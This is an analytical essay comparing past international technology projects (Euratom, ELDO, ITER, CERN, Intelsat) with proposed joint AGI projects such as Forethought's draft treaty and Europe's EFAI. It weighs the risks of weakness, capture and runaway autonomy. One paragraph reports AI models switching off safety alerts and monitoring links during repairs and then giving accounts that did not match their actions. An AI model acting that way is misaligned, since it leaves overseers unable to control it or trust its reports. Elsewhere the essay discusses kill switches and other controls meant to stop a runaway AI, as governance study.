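The United States could block anything, but the other members had some protection because fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond its own. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so European governments could delay a decision on a contract but could not stop it if those three sided with Washington. In practice members decided most things unanimously.

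Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. COMSAT hired contractors on price and quality, and members received a proportional share of the work only if their firms were competitive. This avoided the costs that fair return had imposed on Euratom, but it favoured American firms, which had a large technological lead.

Whether this was capture depends on Intelsat's stated purpose. The United States wanted a global network to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War, and a global network was also the goal set out in the agreements. Without Intelsat, the American telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system that mostly linked rich countries. American control mostly served the organization's purpose, though it disadvantaged other members. The temporary agreements barred regional systems that would compete with Intelsat.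 When France and Germany built a communications satellite in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. That experience supported France's argument that Europe needed Ariane.

American dominance at Intelsat was temporary because the founders had agreed to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes, and Intelsat took over management from COMSAT by 1979. The United States had accepted that it would lose influence in return for a quick start and control over the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. Renegotiation helps the other members less if early decisions cannot be reversed.

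From the 1970s Intelsat faced competition from other satellite systems, and later from undersea cables. Its rules prevented it from charging poor countries more than rich ones, so competition in rich countries pushed its prices down everywhere. Rich members no longer needed it, and the Cold War was over. Members privatized it in 2001, for reasons that had little to do with weakness or runaway autonomy.

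### Projects that may have escaped control

None of these five histories contains a clear case of officials defying the member states as a group. ESRO, which was not one of the five, comes fairly close. The scientists who had proposed it did not want it to compete with their own institutes, so they insisted that its staff provide services and do no research. Its engineers, who had no research of their own, welcomed the chance to build satellites for telecommunications and other practical uses. Within two decades science had fallen to about a tenth of the budget. But France and Belgium wanted the same change, and governments approved it, so the member states kept control of ESRO even though the scientists lost it.

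Five cases are far too few to show that runaway autonomy is rare. Suppose that 45 per cent of all joint technical projects ran away and these five were a random sample. The chance of finding no runaway among them would still be

0.55⁵ = 0.05,

or one in twenty. And the sample is far from random. People remember ELDO because its rockets exploded and CERN because it succeeded, and Forethought chose Intelsat to support a proposal. A joint project that had escaped control while doing secret work might not appear in published histories at all.

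In 1943 Britain merged its atomic bomb research into the American-led Manhattan Project, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from further cooperation. This was close to capture by one partner. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to develop nuclear weapons. The governments permanently lost control of a dangerous technology, though this was not runaway autonomy, because Urenco's management had not defied them.

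The table covers only the five main cases, and its last two columns are judgements that a historian could dispute.

| Project | Who paid | Who held the hardware and staff | Who could say no | Failure | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom research, 1960s | Six governments, by fixed shares | Euratom's four centres and many national laboratories | Any member, after the Hirsch affair | Weakness | Largest members preferred their own reactor programmes |
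| ELDO | Mainly Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Each government, for its own part | Each government, over its own part | Weakness | No central authority to make the parts work together |
| ITER | Seven members, mostly in kind | Domestic agencies until delivery, then the central organization | Any member, on the Council | Weakness, with partial recovery | Agencies bypassed managers, and the Council needed unanimity |
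| CERN | Member governments, mainly in cash | CERN, except for most of the detectors | A majority of members, but no single member over the annual budget | None lasting, though Britain failed to cap costs in the 1960s | Delegates sided with management |
| Intelsat, to 1979 | Members, as investors and customers | Intelsat owned the satellites, and COMSAT managed them | The United States, or enough of the others together | Partial capture, later reduced | American technological lead and majority of votes |

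## Which failure to expect in a joint AI project

No joint AI project was running at the start of December 2026, but seven European governments had just announced a small one. On 2 December the French president's office introduced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), with France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg as founders. The governments want a joint laboratory for frontier AI models that makes Europe less reliant on American and Chinese suppliers, and they expect it to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

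Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the resources at more than a billion euros, much of it in kind. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD, have promised 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering another 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. A consortium of the states would pool this computing time and hold shares in a non-profit laboratory, which would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the hours among them. The governments have not announced how many hours each will provide.

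### What others have proposed since September

Most other proposals would leave AI development to competing companies and supervise them. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that on 23 September the head of OpenAI called for global standards. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a plan for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their markets only if their models pass safety tests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body around the turn of the year. The three companies disagree about whether it should test models itself, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

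On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under its *People must remain in control of the future*, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, but would keep competing. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar idea eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

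A joint project was among the options that Altman described to OpenAI staff in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the remarks, citing unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Under what Altman called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories would merge or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman preferred an agency like the IAEA, and that he also told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

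### The Forethought draft

The Demis plan is only a sketch. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research group Forethought, had set out a joint project in much more detail in January 2026. It contains a plain-English draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But each clause is meant to solve a specific problem, so the draft is useful for seeing how a remedy for one failure can make another more likely.

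Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later as an ordinary member.

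Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, whether or not they join | 10 | Not specified |
| Later investors | 23 | Countries only, not companies |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. This guards against weakness, because smaller members could not stall the project and the largest contributor would have a reason to join. It also invites capture, because the draft's list of major decisions that need more than a simple majority includes neither the annual budget nor the appointment of the project's head.

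The major decisions include which company does the work, what values the AI may have, when to deploy a model and whether a country has kept the rules. They need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, and members counted only the shares that carry votes, the American share would be

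52 / (100 − 23) = 67.5 per cent,

just over two-thirds. If the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held 12 of the 23 points. The founders' consent is therefore the clause that does most to prevent capture, and a negotiator could lose it by copying the wrong page.

Even with that clause, the other members could not use their votes to punish the United States. Enforcement counts as a major decision, and together they would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes.

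### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches guard against capture, such as American forces seizing the data centres once AGI existed. They could also stop officials, a contractor or an AI system that had escaped the members' control.

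The price is a new route to weakness. The draft does not specify whether one founder could shut the project down alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each founder has a 3 per cent chance in any year of using its switch by mistake, in a quarrel, or because an intruder has stolen the means to do it. If one is enough, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year is

1 − 0.97⁹ = 0.24.

If two founders must act together and their lapses are independent, the chance is at most about 3 per cent. But a single founder that sees troops entering a data centre then can't stop them without finding an ally in time. A government that controls a switch alone can also use it to bargain, much as a large contributor does with its unpaid dues. A milder variant, which the United States might find easier to accept, would give each founder a share of the chips and the means to destroy only that share.

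The draft also divides control of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A known mathematical method can divide a key this way. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key. With nine founders, the project could use a curve that takes six points to determine.

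Dividing the weights among the founders guards against capture and theft, but mostly while the model is in storage. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a running data centre might not need the other founders' parts. The division also risks making the project weak, because any four founders could keep a finished model locked. Six founders could also unlock it without the United States, which gives Washington a reason to reject the clause.

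### The contractor and the training ban

The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development, and Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. This guards against the weakness of starting from nothing, because the companies' staff already know how to build large models. But it adds another agent to the chain of delegation. The members would supervise a secretariat that supervises a company, and the company would understand the work much better than the members or the secretariat. All three companies are American or American-owned, so hiring one would also add to Washington's influence.

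Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves the model and checks that it will not be able to automate AI research. Outside countries that respect the limit would receive a share of the profits and limited access to the project's models, and those that break it would lose AI-related trade. Euratom suffered because its largest members preferred their own reactors. The training limit would prevent members from favoring their own AI projects in the same way, but it would also raise the risk of runaway autonomy, because a member that lost confidence in the project would have no alternative.

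A ban on frontier training elsewhere would also make the contractor harder to replace. Members can threaten to replace it only while another company is able to take over, and under the ban every other company would fall further behind each year until only the contractor could do the job.

The project could adjust the 10²⁷ limit as technology changed. Adjusting it is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could apparently decide alone at what point its competitors needed permission.

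Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would settle permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Renegotiation reduced American dominance at Intelsat, but the United States still wanted other members' cooperation when the terms were renegotiated. A government that controlled the first AGI might not need to bargain with anyone.

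### A company or a CERN

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *open global investment*, a model that needs no new international organization. One or more companies develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to foreign governments. The host country, probably the United States, regulates the companies but promises not to nationalize them or force foreign shareholders out. Private investors provide most of the money, and the companies can start under existing law, so the model avoids two common sources of weakness in international organizations.

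Bostrom's model is more exposed to the other two failures. The host government could break its promises, and it could restrict sales abroad without breaking them. The company's managers would answer to many shareholders, few of whom would own enough to make proper supervision worth paying for. This is Vaubel's problem of the unprofitable audit on a larger scale. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Another option is to let data centres run only while enough governments keep sending signed messages. Unlike Forethought's switches, this system would stop the machines when governments did nothing, so a government could object without having to get a message through.

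A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, relies much more on public authority. An internationally governed institution, similar to CERN but with tight security, would do research on advanced AI. A worldwide cap would limit the computing power used for training, and the consortium could halt AI development or withdraw a model in an emergency. Equal votes, as at CERN, would make it harder for one member to capture than Forethought's project. But governments would have to fund it, whereas investors provide the money in Bostrom's model, and the officials in charge would have the power to shut down other people's AI.

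Bostrom objects that such a body would leak secrets. Its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection, which would make spying harder to prevent. CERN never had to solve this problem because it had few secrets to protect.

### Reasons to expect weakness

Cost is the plainest reason to expect weakness. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and the biggest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions a year between them. The UN cannot reliably collect its regular budget of about $3.3 billion. If the founders of Forethought's project paid for one such run in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion together. Split equally, that is $18.75 billion each, nearly six times the UN's regular budget.

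The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. Investors in an AI project would expect a return, which UN members do not, and governments spend far more on defence than on diplomacy. So the project might get the money if leaders came to see AI as a matter of national survival. Forethought makes a similar point, but thinks American leaders are more likely to keep treating AI as an important but ordinary technology.

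EFAI shows what governments offer today. One hundred million hours a year is about 11,400 GPUs running without a break. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, the yearly total is

10⁸ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about a seventh of the 10²⁷ at which Forethought's ban would begin. Newer chips would do better, but the laboratory would still have to spend most of its allowance on one model and nothing on the many smaller projects it plans to support. EFAI's founders did not set out to build AGI, so this limits its ambitions but is not yet a failure. But the combination of shared hours and in-kind gifts is familiar from ITER, as is the risk that the parts will not fit together. Time on seven countries' machines is of little use for a large model unless enough chips are in one place.

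Rivalry also makes weakness more likely. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for shared standards. A company that finds a few weeks of restraint a competitive setback will be reluctant to hand its research to a consortium. Governments are also reluctant to share technology. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the December summit that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year. Such restrictions push other governments towards joint projects, but make the two countries with the most to contribute less likely to join.

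A project that depends on a contractor may also be unable to judge the contractor's work, because the people best qualified to check it could usually earn more doing that kind of work themselves. Members may then lack the information they need to use their legal powers, even if those powers are sufficient.

Finally, councils are slow. ITER's council needed months to agree on reforms even when the project was in trouble. In October 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the speed of AI research because, according to Huxiu, AI may speed up research faster than safety rules can follow. If a board needed six weeks to approve each step, the contractor might already have taken the next one.

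### Reasons to fear autonomy

The features that would keep a project from being weak would also remove most of the usual controls on officials. A legal monopoly makes it hard for governments to control officials by threatening to leave. A government can leave UNESCO without losing access to education, but a small founding country that left Forethought's project would give up its vote, its right to buy advanced chips and any hope of building its own system. Only the United States could credibly threaten to leave.

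Secrecy weakens monitoring. A project guarding its models against theft would let very few people see its work, and those few would come to depend on the staff for explanations. Britain's delegates at CERN sided with the laboratory even without secrecy. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of American congressional leaders knew about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it after becoming president.

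Staff are another control that members can lose, and not only through the staffing rules that Heldt and colleagues linked to slack. Employees can refuse, resign or talk. Suppose a director's plan to defy the members needs the help of 200 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

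The AI systems might not report faithfully either. Huxiu describes two incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which the models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra switched off safety alerts and monitoring links while helping to repair systems, then gave accounts that did not match what they had done. Investigators had no good explanation and had not established whether the models were trying to avoid monitoring. The incidents are small examples of hidden action, and they happened at a company that was looking for such behaviour. An AI system pursuing its own aims would be a different problem from officials pursuing theirs, but members would learn of both through the same staff and reports.

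Members of older organizations have most often controlled them by withholding money, which works because the organizations need it. A project that sold access to the most capable AI in the world could cover its costs from sales and pay its members a profit, so a member that withheld money to punish it might hurt only its own investment. If members' armies and hospitals came to run on the project's models, the project's officials could also threaten to cut off access.

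However, the project's officials have no territory. Its data centres, power stations and chip factories all stand in member countries, so the members could cut off the electricity if a director defied all of them. This makes runaway autonomy unlikely until the project has something that members are afraid to lose. The protection is unequal, though, because the member with the most data centres can act faster and more effectively than the rest.

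### Reasons to expect capture

If a joint project included the United States, the United States would probably have most of the computing power, most of the leading companies and, in Forethought's draft, most of the votes. Its lead in AI may not shrink as its lead in satellites did, because the lead could grow each year if AI speeds up AI research.

The United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to pursue the draft's stated aim of developing advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive uses, so its majority would not by itself amount to capture. Capture would begin if it steered the models towards its own military advantage, or gave its own companies better access than the other members received. The other founders might not notice, because staff who expected Washington's approval to matter more than anyone else's could make these choices without being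 told to, as staff appear to do at the World Bank.

Forethought accepts a large American share in exchange for an agreement because it sees American domination without any partners as the most likely alternative. That is a fair comparison for a government deciding whether to join. But a share that large builds some capture into the project from the start, which is not true of weakness or runaway autonomy.

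### Projects that survive their own founding

Weakness appears to have been much more common than runaway autonomy in older international organizations, but many of them never had much money or power. A joint AI project can become dangerous only if it obtains both, and by then it has avoided the failures that stopped Euratom and ELDO. Because of this selection effect, the projects that become dangerous differ systematically from most projects that governments start.

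The following table uses invented numbers for 100 joint AI projects, each with at most one main failure. Sixty are weak, and 52 of those never raise enough money or never obtain a working ban on rivals. The remaining 48 of the 100 have both the money and the ban, and they include every captured and runaway project.

| Main failure | All 100 projects | The 48 with money and a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
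| Weakness | 60 | 8 (17%) |
| Capture | 20 | 20 (42%) |
| Runaway autonomy | 5 | 5 (10%) |
| None | 15 | 15 (31%) |

Among all 100, weakness has a probability of 60 per cent and runaway autonomy 5 per cent. The two deserve equal concern when a runaway is

60 / 5 = 12

times as harmful. Among the 48, it need be only 8 / 5 = 1.6 times as harmful. Capture is now the most likely failure, and a captured project need do only a quarter as much harm as a runaway one to deserve equal concern.

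Which column to use depends on the decision. A foreign minister deciding whether a joint project is worth years of diplomacy should look at all 100, because the effort will most likely produce something too small to matter. A lawyer drafting its voting and inspection clauses should look at the 48, because those clauses will have little effect on a project that never gets going.

The selection effect has limits, because a project can win its money and monopoly and later lose them. Each generation of models would need another round of investment, and a change of government in one large member could end that funding. A trillion dollars would also most likely come because the richest member wanted the project on its own terms, so getting the money is some evidence of capture.

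### How harmful weakness could be

The factor of 12 is easy to exceed if a weak project merely wastes money. Give that outcome a harm of 10 and a runaway project a harm of 1,000, both invented, and runaway autonomy is 100 times as bad. But weakness could be worse than waste. Forethought worries that a slow, bureaucratic project could fall behind competitors, or that its incompetence could itself let AI systems take over. Suppose one weak project in ten ends in a disaster as bad as a runaway. The average harm of weakness is then

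0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109,

and a runaway is only about nine times as bad. Among all 100 projects, weakness again deserves more concern. Among the 48 with money and a monopoly, runaway autonomy still deserves more.

People who disagree about joint AI projects often seem to disagree about that one-in-ten figure. Those who think careless companies will build dangerous AI if the project fails should fear weakness most, while those who think competition and ordinary regulation will manage fairly well have much less reason to fear a weak project and more reason to ask whether a strong one is safe.

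### Remedies that work against each other

No voting rule reduces all three dangers. A veto for each founder would guard against capture but invite deadlock, which can stall the work or shield the staff from oversight. Majority voting weighted by equity avoids deadlock but gives control to the largest shareholder. A rule could, for instance, let any three founders halt a training run for 30 days but require a larger majority to extend the halt. Forethought considers even a pause of a few months very valuable. Such a rule would be less disruptive than a permanent veto, though a determined minority might still use it repeatedly.

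Lall's remedy of protecting officials from meddling governments is difficult to apply to a joint AI project. One of Lall's two protections is work that is hard to monitor, but AI development is so hard to monitor that it would shield officials from all the members at once, which is too much protection. The other is outside allies, who also bring scrutiny. The project would lack them, because charities and journalists, who can publicize a food agency's quarrels, would know almost nothing about a secret laboratory.

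Openness would address this but would mean giving up the monopoly. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues propose making all AI research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delaying superintelligence until 2040. Officials would find it much harder to hide what they were doing, and no member could keep the results for itself. But countries that broke the agreement could use the published research too, so the plan relies on rivals being able to destroy each other's computing power as a deterrent.

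Inspectors inside the project are a compromise between secrecy and publication. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialized internal audits beyond ordinary government oversight, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development and plan responses to an attempt to seize power from within. Whether this helps depends on who reads the reports. Auditors would be little use against a runaway director if they answered to that director, or against capture if they answered to a board with an American majority. Sending the reports to all nine founders would cover both cases without giving anyone a new veto.

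They would also give spies nine governments to target. If each government had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. A founder could reduce that risk by sending its own cleared inspectors to read the reports on site, provided that it had people who could understand the reports and that the project's staff did not recruit those people first.
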